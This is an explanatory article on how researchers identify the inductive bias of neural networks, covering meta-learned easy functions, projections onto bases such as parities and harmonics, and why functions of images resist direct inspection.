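# Interpreting learned functions in high dimensions: what ground-truth labels and chosen bases can show about inductive bias

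## Background: functions, inductive bias and projections

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system arrive at one function rather than another when both fit its training data equally well. A function here is any rule that turns an input, such as a number or an image, into an output. Every system that learns from a finite set of examples and then handles new cases has an inductive bias, including animal brains and artificial neural networks. The bias is hard to identify because it rarely appears in the system's design. Researchers can look for functions that the system learns easily, and if such a function takes a single number as input, they can graph it. They have to study a function of images indirectly, by comparing it with labels that people have already given the images or by breaking it up into simpler reference functions.

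### Three points and two curves

Suppose a quantity y is 4 at x = 4, 8 at x = 8 and 11 at x = 11. The straight line y = x goes through all three points, and so does y = x + 5 sin(πx), a curve that swings five units above and below the line and crosses it at every whole number. At x = 9.5 the line has the value 9.5 and the curve has the value 4.5, but the three measurements fit both equally well.

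The data alone give no reason to bet on the line, though most people would. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with the same three points. The paper allows only the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as inputs and outputs, so the possible functions can be counted. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) pass through the three points, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them take each value from 0 to 18 at x = 0. Someone who began with no preference among functions would therefore know as little about x = 0 after seeing the data as before.

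We can't justify preferring a straight line just by arguing that there are few lines, so one is less likely to fit by luck. With arithmetic that wraps round at 19, there are 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or lower. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 functions, all of which begin x³ − 4x² and differ only in their last two terms. One member fits the three points exactly and has the value 9 at x = 0. They picked the leading terms after seeing the data, but the family's size doesn't reveal this. Formally, neither family is better, since each does well if it contains the true function and badly otherwise. Experience with earlier problems doesn't justify the preference either, since applying it to a new problem is itself generalising from data.

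So the learning system has to determine which of the functions that fit the data is chosen. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an explicit example. A polynomial of very high degree, flexible enough to fit almost any points, is trained with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of each power xʲ, with γ greater than 1. Many settings of the coefficients still fit perfectly, but the penalty grows steeply with the power, so the fitted curve uses high powers only where low ones fail. For points on a straight line, the curve is that line or very near it. Wilson calls this preference among solutions that fit equally well a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction bias, which would rule out everything except straight lines from the start.

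Neural networks often have no such penalty in their code. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls their bias implicit because nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it. This bias can also be hard to guess. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* (Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham, 2023) reports that a two-layer and an eight-layer network trained on the same three data points filled in the space between and around those points differently, for no obvious reason.

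### Names for the parts

An everyday example from AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, helps explain the vocabulary. Someone wants to predict how energetic they will feel over time. For a couple of days they log their energy level whenever they get the chance, then connect the points with straight lines and extend the outermost lines in both directions.

The true course of their energy is the **target function**, the rule that assigns the correct output to each input. The method of joining the dots is the **learner**, and the resulting jagged line is the **learned function**. For a neural network, the learner is the whole training procedure: the architecture, the initial weights (the network's adjustable numbers, usually drawn at random by a fixed recipe), the learning rule and the stopping rule. Changing any of these gives a different learner, possibly with a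 different bias. Dorrell and colleagues make this point about the learning rate and the initial weights, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) makes it about activation functions, the simple nonlinear formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs.

The **input distribution** is the probability distribution from which inputs come, and its support is the set of inputs that can occur. **Generalisation error** is the average error of the learned function on new inputs from that distribution. For yes-or-no labels this is the probability of a wrong answer, and for numerical outputs it is usually the average squared difference from the target. It can be large even when the error on the training data is zero. In the energy log example, the jagged line is accurate between closely spaced entries. Beyond the last entry it rises or falls for ever, while real energy goes up and down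 with the day, and logging more entries doesn't fix this. The generalisation error is therefore small if the input distribution covers only the logged days, but very large if it also includes next month. According to AISafety.info, this matters because an AI that learns what people value will probably meet situations unlike its training data, and its inductive bias will then determine how it acts.

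*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. As a definition of **inductive bias**, this is surely right but too broad to measure. Dorrell and colleagues concede that the notion has no rigorous definition beyond tie-breaking, so they use a measurable criterion, which is that a learner is biased towards the functions it generalises with low error. If a learner trains on 30 labelled points and then labels new points almost correctly, it has found a function close to the target among the vast set that fit those 30 points. A "preference" in this sense is a regularity in what training produces, and the learner need not internally represent simplicity, smoothness or any similar property.

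### What "the network learned" can mean

A sentence such as "the network learned addition" may be about the target function, the function produced by one training run, the functions that the learner generalises easily, or the mechanism inside the network. Evidence about one of these is often not evidence about the others.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still fit the training set almost perfectly, but inevitably did badly on test images. A perfect training score is therefore a poor guide to whether the learned function resembles any target function outside the training data.

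A single training run can also mislead about the learner. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on models trained with three orderings of the same data and five random seeds for the initial weights. These differences did not affect accuracy on inputs like the training data, but on unfamiliar kinds of input they commonly shifted accuracy by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. Each run produces only one of the functions the learner might have learned, so a claim about inductive bias needs either many runs or a theory that covers them.

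*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) considers two systems that add numbers modulo p. One is a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single shared rule. Their predictions are identical, including the confidence attached to each answer. The difference appears only when someone changes their internals. Changing one table entry alters the answer for one pair, whereas changing the shared rule alters the answers for every pair. For p = 5, the table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions and the shared rule allows 4.

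Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, find the same freedom in a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. Inserting any invertible matrix Q after the first step and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁, but it can greatly change the activity in the middle layer. They chose weights that made the middle-layer activity patterns, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. Generalisation error depends only on inputs and outputs, so an inductive bias defined through it does not determine the network's internal mechanism.

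### Inner products and projections

When nobody can draw a function, it helps to have a number for how far it resembles another function that people already understand. The **inner product** of two functions f and g is the average of their product over the input distribution:

⟨f, g⟩ = average of f(x)g(x)

With finitely many inputs, the inner product of f and g is the sum of f(x)g(x)p(x) over all inputs x, where p(x) is the probability of x. If both functions always output +1 or −1, this equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). An inner product of 0.8 then means they agree on 90% of inputs, and 0 means they agree on half.

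The inner product of a function with itself is its squared size. The squared size of the difference between a target and a learned function is the average squared difference between their outputs, which is the generalisation error when outputs are numerical. The inner product therefore measures errors and resemblances on the same scale.

Two functions are **orthogonal** when their inner product is zero. A **basis** is a set of reference functions whose weighted sums can produce every function of interest. In an orthonormal basis, each function has size 1 and any two different functions are orthogonal. Such a basis is convenient because the weight of f on a basis function b, called its **coefficient**, is ⟨f, b⟩. The **projection** of f onto b is this coefficient times b, which is the part of f that lies along b. The **residual** is what remains of f after subtracting a chosen set of projections.

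If c₁, c₂ and so on are the coefficients of f in an orthonormal basis, then

⟨f, f⟩ = c₁² + c₂² + …

This is Parseval's theorem, and it holds because the product of any two different basis functions averages to zero. For example, if a function of size 1 has a coefficient of 0.9 on one basis function, that projection accounts for 81% of the function's squared size, leaving 19% for all the other projections combined.

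### AND as a sum of four products

Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let −1 stand for "true", which keeps the algebra simple. Logical AND is then −1 only when both inputs are −1. O'Donnell (2021) uses AND as a running example, with the four products 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ as the basis.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
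| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

To get the coefficient on x₁x₂, multiply the last two columns row by row, which gives +1, −1, −1, −1, and take the average, −½. The same steps give ½ for each of the other three basis functions. Hence

AND(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

When both inputs are −1, the right-hand side is ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, which is the correct value of AND. Each of the four squared coefficients is ¼, so they add up to 1, the squared size of AND.

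The product x₁x₂ is a **parity**, the product of a set of inputs that are each +1 or −1. A parity is +1 if an even number of its inputs are −1, and −1 if the number is odd, so flipping any one of them flips the output. The single inputs x₁ and x₂ are also parities, and the constant 1 is by convention the parity of no inputs. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ parities, and O'Donnell proves that they form an orthonormal basis when all combinations of input values are equally likely.

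If we leave out the parity x₁x₂, the other three projections add up to ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which takes the values 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 down the rows of the table. Each value is off by ½, and the residual accounts for a quarter of the squared size of AND. The sign is still correct in every row, so the residual doesn't matter to anyone who needs only a yes or a no. How much a residual matters therefore depends on the kind of error one cares about.

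The coefficients also depend on the input distribution. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, then x₁x₂ is always 1, x₁ and x₂ are the same function, and AND is x₁, so the four basis functions reduce to two. When every combination of inputs still occurs but some are more likely than others, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) offers a partial fix, which is to divide each parity by the probability of the input values it involves, up to a constant factor. Each rescaled parity is then orthogonal to those on smaller subsets of its own inputs, but not in general to all the others.

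A function of two binary inputs hardly needs this machinery, since the whole function fits in a table of four rows. But a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is an input of 784 numbers. We can plot a function of one or two inputs to see what it is, but it is less clear how to do this for a function of 784. Dorrell and colleagues, whose method searches for functions that a learner generalises easily, met this difficulty as soon as they tried the method on such images.

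## Finding the functions a learner generalises easily

To find a function that a learner generalises easily, Dorrell and colleagues train a second neural network, the **meta-learner**, to supply the labels. The meta-learner turns each input into a number, so it acts as a candidate target function. The researchers gradually adjust its weights until the learner, after training on a few of the labels, predicts the others accurately. The finished meta-learner is a function that this learner generalises well.

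### The search, step by step

Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw a set of inputs from a chosen input distribution.
2. Label all of them with the meta-learner.
3. Give the learner fresh initial weights and train it on about 30 of the labelled inputs.
4. Run the trained learner on the remaining inputs and compare its outputs with the meta-learner's labels.
5. Adjust the meta-learner's weights slightly to make the two agree better.

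The last step uses gradient descent, which requires knowing how a small change in the meta-learner's weights affects the learner's final error. The change alters the training labels, which alter the trained learner and so its predictions. The derivative has to be computed through the learner's entire training run, so the basic method works only for learners whose training is differentiable.

The quantity that the meta-learner minimises is

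L = L_g + L_d, where L_g = Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is the meta-learner's label for the held-out input i and ẑᵢ is the trained learner's prediction, so L_g is the learner's generalisation error. With L_g alone, the search would usually end with a function that gives every input the same label, since almost any learner generalises a constant. The term L_d prevents this by penalising labels that are far from a uniform spread between −1 and 1, as constant labels are. L_d is the Sinkhorn divergence between the labels and that spread, a measure of how far one set of values would have to move to match the other.

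This yields one function, but a learner usually generalises many functions well. Dorrell and colleagues therefore train a series of meta-learners, and add a penalty to the loss of each new one, f′, for overlap with every earlier one, fᵢ:

L_orthog = Σᵢ (Σₙ fᵢ(xₙ) f′(xₙ))²

The inner sum runs over the inputs in the dataset and estimates the inner product of the two functions, up to a constant factor. The penalty is zero only when the new function is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The learner still trains the same way, fitting whatever labels the current meta-learner supplies.

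### Checks against known answers

Dorrell and colleagues first tried the method on learners whose inductive bias was already known from theory. Ridge regression penalises large weights and fits a weighted sum of the inputs, so it can only produce linear functions. For inputs on a circle, the meta-learner found labels that a straight line separates. With the orthogonality penalty, it found two orthogonal linear functions and then a third function that the learner generalised badly. This is correct because at most two weighted sums of two inputs can be orthogonal to each other.

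The kernel learner in the harder test was a network with three inputs and a large hidden layer of fixed random weights, in which only the output weights were trainable. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the functions that kernel-weighted averaging over the input distribution only rescales, and the rescaling factor is the eigenvalue. A kernel learner needs fewer examples to learn an eigenfunction with a larger eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, this network's eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines. Among the non-constant harmonics, the three first-order ones vary most slowly, each rising steadily from one side of the sphere to the other, and they have the largest eigenvalues. The second-order harmonics come next.

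A single meta-learner found a function with 99% of its norm in the first-order harmonics. In a series of six, the first three functions overlapped 96% with the first-order harmonics, and the next three overlapped 91% with the second-order harmonics. The search had no access to the kernel or its eigenfunctions, so these results are good evidence that it can recover a bias without a theory of the learner.

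However, the label term made the first part of the test easier. Slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so the values of a first-order harmonic are spread evenly between its minimum and maximum, which is the distribution that L_d rewards. No second-order harmonic has evenly spread values, so the term penalised the correct answer for the second set of three, which may explain some of the lower overlap. Dorrell and colleagues replaced the Sinkhorn divergence with two other measures and got over 99% each time, but all three measures compared the labels with the same uniform distribution. They report that forcing the labels to have a variance of 1 also works, and this constraint doesn't favour either set.

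To check whether the orthogonality penalty was necessary, they reran the search nine times without it. Every run found an approximation to a first-order harmonic, never a second-order function. The three first-order harmonics share one eigenvalue, so every weighted sum of them is equally easy, and each run found a different sum. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, report a similar result for a closely related search on photographs, in which different starting points led to similar or even identical functions.

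When the functions a learner generalises easily aren't already known, the search's results are plausible but harder to verify. For an ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained by gradient descent, the search found six smooth functions of increasing frequency. Dorrell and colleagues also applied it to a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses as neurons do. This network modelled the detection of timing differences between the two ears, so its input could be reduced to a single number and they could plot the functions. The search again found slowly varying functions first, and the network reproduced each later one less accurately.

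### Two learners, and learners without gradients

The same search can show how a design choice affects the bias. Dorrell and colleagues build two learners that differ in one respect, train both on the meta-learner's labels, and minimise the first learner's error minus the second's. This steers the search towards functions that the first learner generalises and the second does not. When they compared a kernel learner with linear regression, the search found a nonlinear labelling on which the kernel learner's error was a tenth of linear regression's. The method has trouble when the two learners are similar, which limits its use because researchers often want to understand a small design change.

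Comparing learners on tasks that people have chosen can mislead. Atanov and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, with a plain network without this structure. On labellings built from human categories, the correlation between their scores was 0.8, which suggested that they generalised the same tasks. The correlation fell to 0.17 when the comparison also included labellings found by searching with the convolutional network.

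Nobody can differentiate through an animal's learning, so Dorrell and colleagues replace gradient descent with an evolutionary search that requires only the learner's errors. The search samples many meta-learners, measures the full loss for each, and shifts the sampling towards those that did best. They tested it on the kernel learner from the sphere experiment, not on an animal. The search recovered functions of increasing frequency but missed one of the three first-order harmonics. It also requires an untrained learner in every round, and an animal remembers the previous task, so an experimenter would need many animals or tasks that do not interfere with each other.

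### Is an easy function a likely choice?

The abstract by Dorrell and colleagues describes easy-to-generalise functions as "exactly those the circuit chooses to explain incomplete data". In one sense this is nearly true by definition, since a learner that generalises a function f from 30 points has learned f rather than another function that fits them. But the learner might not often learn f from other data, and it might not learn f if an equally easy function fitted the same points.

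Suppose an artificial learner works through a numbered list of 1,000 functions, each with outputs of +1 or −1, and returns the first one that fits its training data. Any two of the functions disagree on half of all inputs. This learner has an extreme bias towards function 1 over function 1,000. But if the training data are 30 points labelled by function 1,000, any given earlier function has only a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of fitting them, or about one in a billion. The learner therefore returns the wrong function less than once in a million runs, and by the error criterion the first and last functions are almost equally easy. With only three points, about one in eight of the earlier functions fits by luck, and the learner almost never reaches function 1,000. The criterion reveals the bias only when the data are scarce enough for several functions to fit, so its result depends partly on the number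 of training points.

Atanov and colleagues come closest to testing the claim directly. They trained two copies of a network on the same labels with different random choices, then counted how often the copies agreed on new images. They used this agreement score to measure how well the network can generalise a labelling. They then took pairs of labellings, trained a network only on images where the two matched, and tested it on images where they differed. Both labellings therefore fitted the training data perfectly. When one labelling had a clearly higher agreement score, the network's predictions followed that one. When the scores were close, its predictions matched neither labelling better than chance. Yet in most of these cases separately trained copies still agreed with each other, so they had learned some third function that also fitted the training images.

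This supports the claim as a statement about ranking, since the learner usually produced the easier of two functions. It also shows that a function can be easy and fit the data and still not be what the learner produces. Two details weaken the comparison with the meta-learner's criterion. First, Atanov and colleagues measured the scores on random samples of images, while the contest used a filtered set with a different input distribution. Second, the scores measure agreement rather than accuracy. Atanov and colleagues prove that a test accuracy of p requires an agreement score of at least 2p − 1, but two networks can agree closely and both be wrong.

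*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on images in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always much easier to decode from the network's internal activity than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The same order held in untrained networks. Decoding shows what information is present rather than what determines the output, so this is only indirect evidence about the learned function.

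One could instead define the bias by what the learner tends to produce, without a target function. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, do this for a proposed set of underlying states, such as the board positions that different sequences of moves in a game can lead to. They give each state a random label of 0 or 1, train the learner on a small sample, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat with new labels. If the learner's bias respects the states, inputs with the same state should get the same prediction in every round, and inputs with different states should often get different ones. The second condition rules out a learner that gives every input the same prediction, as L_d also does. They do not score accuracy, because more than one labelling of the unseen states can be legitimate.

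Their method can reveal a bias that isn't apparent from good performance. A network trained to predict planetary orbits did so accurately, even for new solar systems. But when they trained it further on a few examples of gravitational force, the forces it predicted elsewhere implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The method requires the researcher to propose the states in advance, whereas the meta-learner can find a function that nobody had thought of.

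Psychologists have a third approach, iterated learning, in which each person's answer generates the data that the next person sees. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that if the learners are Bayesian, their answers eventually follow their prior, the probability they gave each hypothesis before seeing any data. This would directly measure how likely a learner is to choose each hypothesis, without needing gradients. But *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that the result assumes everyone in the chain has the same posterior, the probabilities they give after seeing the data. Neural networks are generally far from ideal Bayesian learners, and a chain of them can degenerate instead of converging to a prior.

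### When errors add up

Even if each extracted function is a likely choice, it is a separate question whether the whole series describes the learner. For a kernel learner it does. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, estimate the average error on a noiseless target as

average error = E₀ × Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the target's coefficient on eigenfunction i, and Lᵢ is the learnability of that eigenfunction, the average fraction of it that the learned function recovers. The factor E₀ depends on the kernel and the amount of data but not on the target. Suppose a target has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 on two eigenfunctions with learnabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The sum is 0.1² × 0.36 + 0.5² × 0.64, or about 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from the second eigenfunction. Anyone who knows the learner's error on every eigenfunction can therefore work out its error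 on any target.

Simon and colleagues also prove that the learnabilities of all the functions in a complete orthogonal basis add up to at most the number of training examples. A kernel learner with 30 examples can therefore fully recover at most 30 orthogonal functions, so the list of easy functions is fairly short. The six functions from the sphere experiment are only the start of that list.

Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that errors do not add in this way for nonlinear learners, and expect the series to be only a helpful guide for them. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, give an example of how badly addition can fail. Their inputs were 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target was a sum of ten parities:

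x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

A five-layer network learned this sum almost perfectly. With the same settings, it learned essentially nothing when the target was the last parity alone. That parity has a squared size of 1, so if the errors from learning each parity separately added up, the network would have an error of about 1 on the sum. The measured coefficients of the learned function show why it did better. The network learned x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and so on, and each parity made the next easier to learn. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that relaxes this pattern, so that a new parity can build on several earlier ones together or introduce more than one new input at a time.

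The orthogonality penalty would work poorly for this learner. If the first meta-learner found x₁, the penalty would apply to every function with a coefficient on x₁, including the whole staircase. The search would then be limited to staircases without their first step, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn staircases that lack enough of their lower steps. A researcher could end up with a list of orthogonal functions, each correctly identified as easy, and no sign that the learner can also learn a tenth-order parity when the target contains the right lower-order parities.

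### What the result depends on

The extracted function also depends on the researcher's choices, including the input distribution. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) calculate this effect for linear networks whose inputs form clusters. The eigenvalue of a direction is the average variance within the clusters plus a term that grows with the share of inputs whose cluster lies in that direction. For example, if two clusters at right angles are each centred at distance 1 from the origin with a variance of 0.1, and one contains 95% of the inputs, the eigenvalues are 1.05 for its direction and 0.15 for the other. Swapping the clusters' shares swaps the eigenvalues, although the network is the same. Lim and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small convolutional network trained on photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water and 95%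 of landbirds in front of land. The components with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background, not the bird.

The search can only find functions that the meta-learner can represent. Dorrell and colleagues tried several meta-learners on the ordinary two-hidden-layer network. Those with two, three or four hidden layers all found three approximately first-order harmonics and three second-order ones. A linear meta-learner found at most three orthogonal functions that generalised, because there are only three orthogonal linear functions of three inputs. Someone who used only the linear version might have concluded that the learner was nearly linear. Dorrell and colleagues therefore recommend a meta-learner slightly larger than the learner.

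With images, the choice can be less obvious. When the labelling network used by Atanov and colleagues received raw pixels, many of the labellings it found seemed to follow colour. When it received features from a network that had learned to ignore changes of colour, the labellings looked more like object categories, such as vehicles against various backgrounds. The learner trained on raw pixels in both cases. They also found that a labelling network with random, untrained weights could score about as well as their optimised ones. Such a learner evidently generalises well on many functions, so the form of the search strongly influences which of them a researcher sees.

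The learner's initial weights also affect the result, and can matter as much as its architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models to separate the two effects. They kept the tasks fixed and used meta-learning to adjust the learner's starting weights until one training step was enough to do well on a new task of the same kind. They did this for four architectures: a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers), a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads its input in sequence and keeps a running memory) and a transformer (which compares all parts of its input at once).

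In the simplest task, the networks learned a logical rule about 16 objects from a few examples. With five examples and random initial weights, accuracy after 200 steps ranged from 64% to 73% across architectures and input formats. With tuned weights it ranged from 82% to 86% after a single step, so the differences had mostly disappeared. They were more persistent when the task was to sort handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets into 20 classes, with five examples of each:

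| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Weights tuned on all training alphabets, 1 step | Weights tuned on ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Tuning brought the transformer from far behind the convolutional network to almost level with it, but the transformer lost much more accuracy when the tuning alphabets were less varied. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except where a network must generalise far beyond the tasks used for tuning. This conclusion seems right for the transformer but too strong for the LSTM, which did badly throughout. Their procedure also tunes a separate learning rate and update direction for each weight, so the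 gains do not come from the initial weights alone.

Tuned weights can also produce a bias strong enough to override the data. In another task, networks learned to compute remainders after division. Their weights were tuned on divisors from 1 to 20, and the networks were tested on divisors from 21 to 40. A tuned LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.018 on the familiar divisors and 112.8 on the new ones, even though its training examples covered every number in the range. With random weights and the same single step, its error on the new divisors was 37.6. Plots of a tuned LSTM given fewer examples show it fitting data from the new divisors with curves like those of the old ones. The meta-learner of Dorrell and colleagues would presumably find different functions easiest for the tuned and random versions of this LSTM, even though they share an architecture.

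### One problem for another

Dorrell and colleagues write that their tool turns the problem of identifying a learner's inductive bias into the problem of interpreting a function that the learner generalises easily, which they regard as hard but tractable. When the inputs lay on a circle or a sphere, they could colour the points by label and look at the pattern. For higher-dimensional inputs, they compared the function with known digit labels in one experiment and projected it onto the input neurons of a model fruit-fly circuit in another.

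A very simple function can be hard to recognise. Atanov and colleagues labelled photographs according to whether the green value of one pixel was above a threshold. A network trained on these labels reached 96% accuracy on new photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, and fell to chance when they randomised only that pixel, so it had learned the rule. The labels would look random to a person looking at the two groups of photographs.

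## Why a function of many inputs cannot simply be inspected

A graph would reveal the green-pixel rule immediately if its horizontal axis were the green value of the pixel that matters. Someone who doesn't know which pixel that is has to search for it, and other functions depend on thousands of pixels together. There are too many possible images to try and too many possible terms to list. Most slices through such a function look flat, and real data cover only a small part of its input space.

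### Too many points, too many terms

To graph a function of one number, we might compute its value at ten evenly spaced inputs and join the dots. The same grid for two numbers has 100 points, and for the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 greyscale image it has 10⁷⁸⁴. A computer evaluating a billion billion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have evaluated fewer than 10³⁶ by now. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

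A formula can describe a function without listing its values, but a general formula is also too long to inspect. A weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant has 785 coefficients. Adding every square and every product of two pixels brings the total to 308,505, and adding all the degree-three terms brings it to about 81 million. A person won't learn much by reading 308,505 coefficients, even though a computer can fit them.

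The number of terms depends on the basis as well as on the number of inputs, and it grows faster for waves than for polynomials. A wave over one input has one frequency, so the number of waves below a frequency v is proportional to v. A wave over two inputs has a frequency along each axis, so it can be represented as a point in a plane, and the waves below v fill a circle whose area grows like v². For d inputs, the number of these waves, called Fourier modes, grows like vᵈ. Doubling the frequency limit for 784 inputs therefore multiplies the number of modes by about 10²³⁶, whereas the number of polynomial terms of degree k grows only like dᵏ.

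### Slices and maps

A function of many inputs can look nearly constant on almost every random slice even when it varies. Suppose a function of 3,072 numbers, the size of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, has a slope of 1 along one direction and doesn't vary along any perpendicular direction. If a researcher who doesn't know that direction plots the function along a random line, the slope of the plot is the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction. The squared cosines of the angles between a line and all 3,072 axes add up to 1, so each is 1/3,072 on average and a typical cosine is about 1/55. The chance that the plot has even a tenth of the true slope is below one in ten million. A random plane is hardly better, with a typical slope of about 1/39.

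In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) shuffled the pixels of photographs and plotted the classes that trained image classifiers assigned on planes through the resulting noise images. The plots were smooth and uniform, with few features. They also proved that a function of many inputs that changes gradually has nearly the same value at most points. For example, suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, and its output can go from 0 to 1 only over at least a fifth of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Their bound then puts the output within 0.1 of its median for over 99.9% of random-pixel images. But if a well-chosen change of a hundredth of that distance can take the output from 0 to 1, the bound gives no information, so for real networks the plots are probably better evidence than the proof.

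To see more structure, Somepalli and colleagues draw planes through three real images. Three images determine a plane, as three points do in ordinary space, and each point on it is a blend of the three. They classify a grid of blends and colour each by the class the network assigns. The resulting maps differ visibly between architectures. On one plane, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which lack the usual convolutional layers, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks did not. Fully connected networks had more fragmented regions than the others.

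They also measured how often two training runs assign the same class to a blend, using 500 planes with 2,500 points each. With a standard optimiser, separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, agreed on 84% of points, and copies of the vision transformer agreed on 75%. This is useful evidence about inductive bias because it covers many runs and includes blends with no correct label. It shows that a learner generalises between training examples in a repeatable way, but it doesn't identify the function learned there.

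Each map covers two dimensions and leaves out the other 3,070. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that images are surrounded by a large subspace in which the boundary with another class is only slightly further away than at its nearest point. An image can therefore look far from the boundary on a map even though the boundary is close in many directions outside the plane. *SplineCam* (2023) computes the boundaries within a plane exactly, which removes errors due to a coarse grid, but the result still covers only two dimensions.

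Other maps compress a whole dataset into two dimensions instead of showing a slice through it, so inputs that are far apart can land on the same spot. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, applied eight such methods to the corners of high-dimensional cubes. No corner of a cube lies between the others, but many appeared to in the two-dimensional pictures. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) draws maps of this kind for language models, but only for display, and takes its measurements at the original points.

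### Are new images outside the training data?

A classifier assigns a class to every possible arrangement of pixels, and almost all of these arrangements are noise. Training and test photographs occupy a tiny part of this space, so a high test score is no evidence of how the classifier behaves on most inputs. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin x with a degree-nine polynomial that stays within 0.01 of sin x between −π and π but exceeds it by about 796 at 3π. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain functions of very many inputs, but the guarantee requires restricting the class of functions in advance.

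Researchers disagree about where "outside the data" begins. Balestriero and colleagues use the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points with non-negative weights. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They count a prediction as interpolation if the new input lies in the hull and as extrapolation otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition and argued that high-dimensional data require extrapolation because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its surface. In a ball of 784 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.96% of the volume.

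Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. A new point is likely to fall in the convex hull of the training points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is roughly 10¹¹⁵ when d is 784. Images are not spread evenly, so the researchers also tested real images, describing each one by randomly chosen outputs from an inner layer of a pretrained network. With 10 of the layer's 512 outputs, 95% of test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, lay in the hull of the training images. The share fell to 52% with 20 outputs and 14% with 30. They conclude that deep networks almost always extrapolate, and that this does not indicate poor generalisation.

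Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but this does not ensure that new images fall inside the convex hull of earlier ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data on a curve, where a single number gives each point's position. If the curve bent through many dimensions, new points still fell outside the hull. A circle shows why, because any new point on it lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones.

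But one can also describe each point on a circle by its angle, and then a new point lies between its neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this point in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* and tests it on networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 units. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs them, reduced this layer's activity to four or eight numbers without losing classification accuracy. In these coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay in the hull of the training images.

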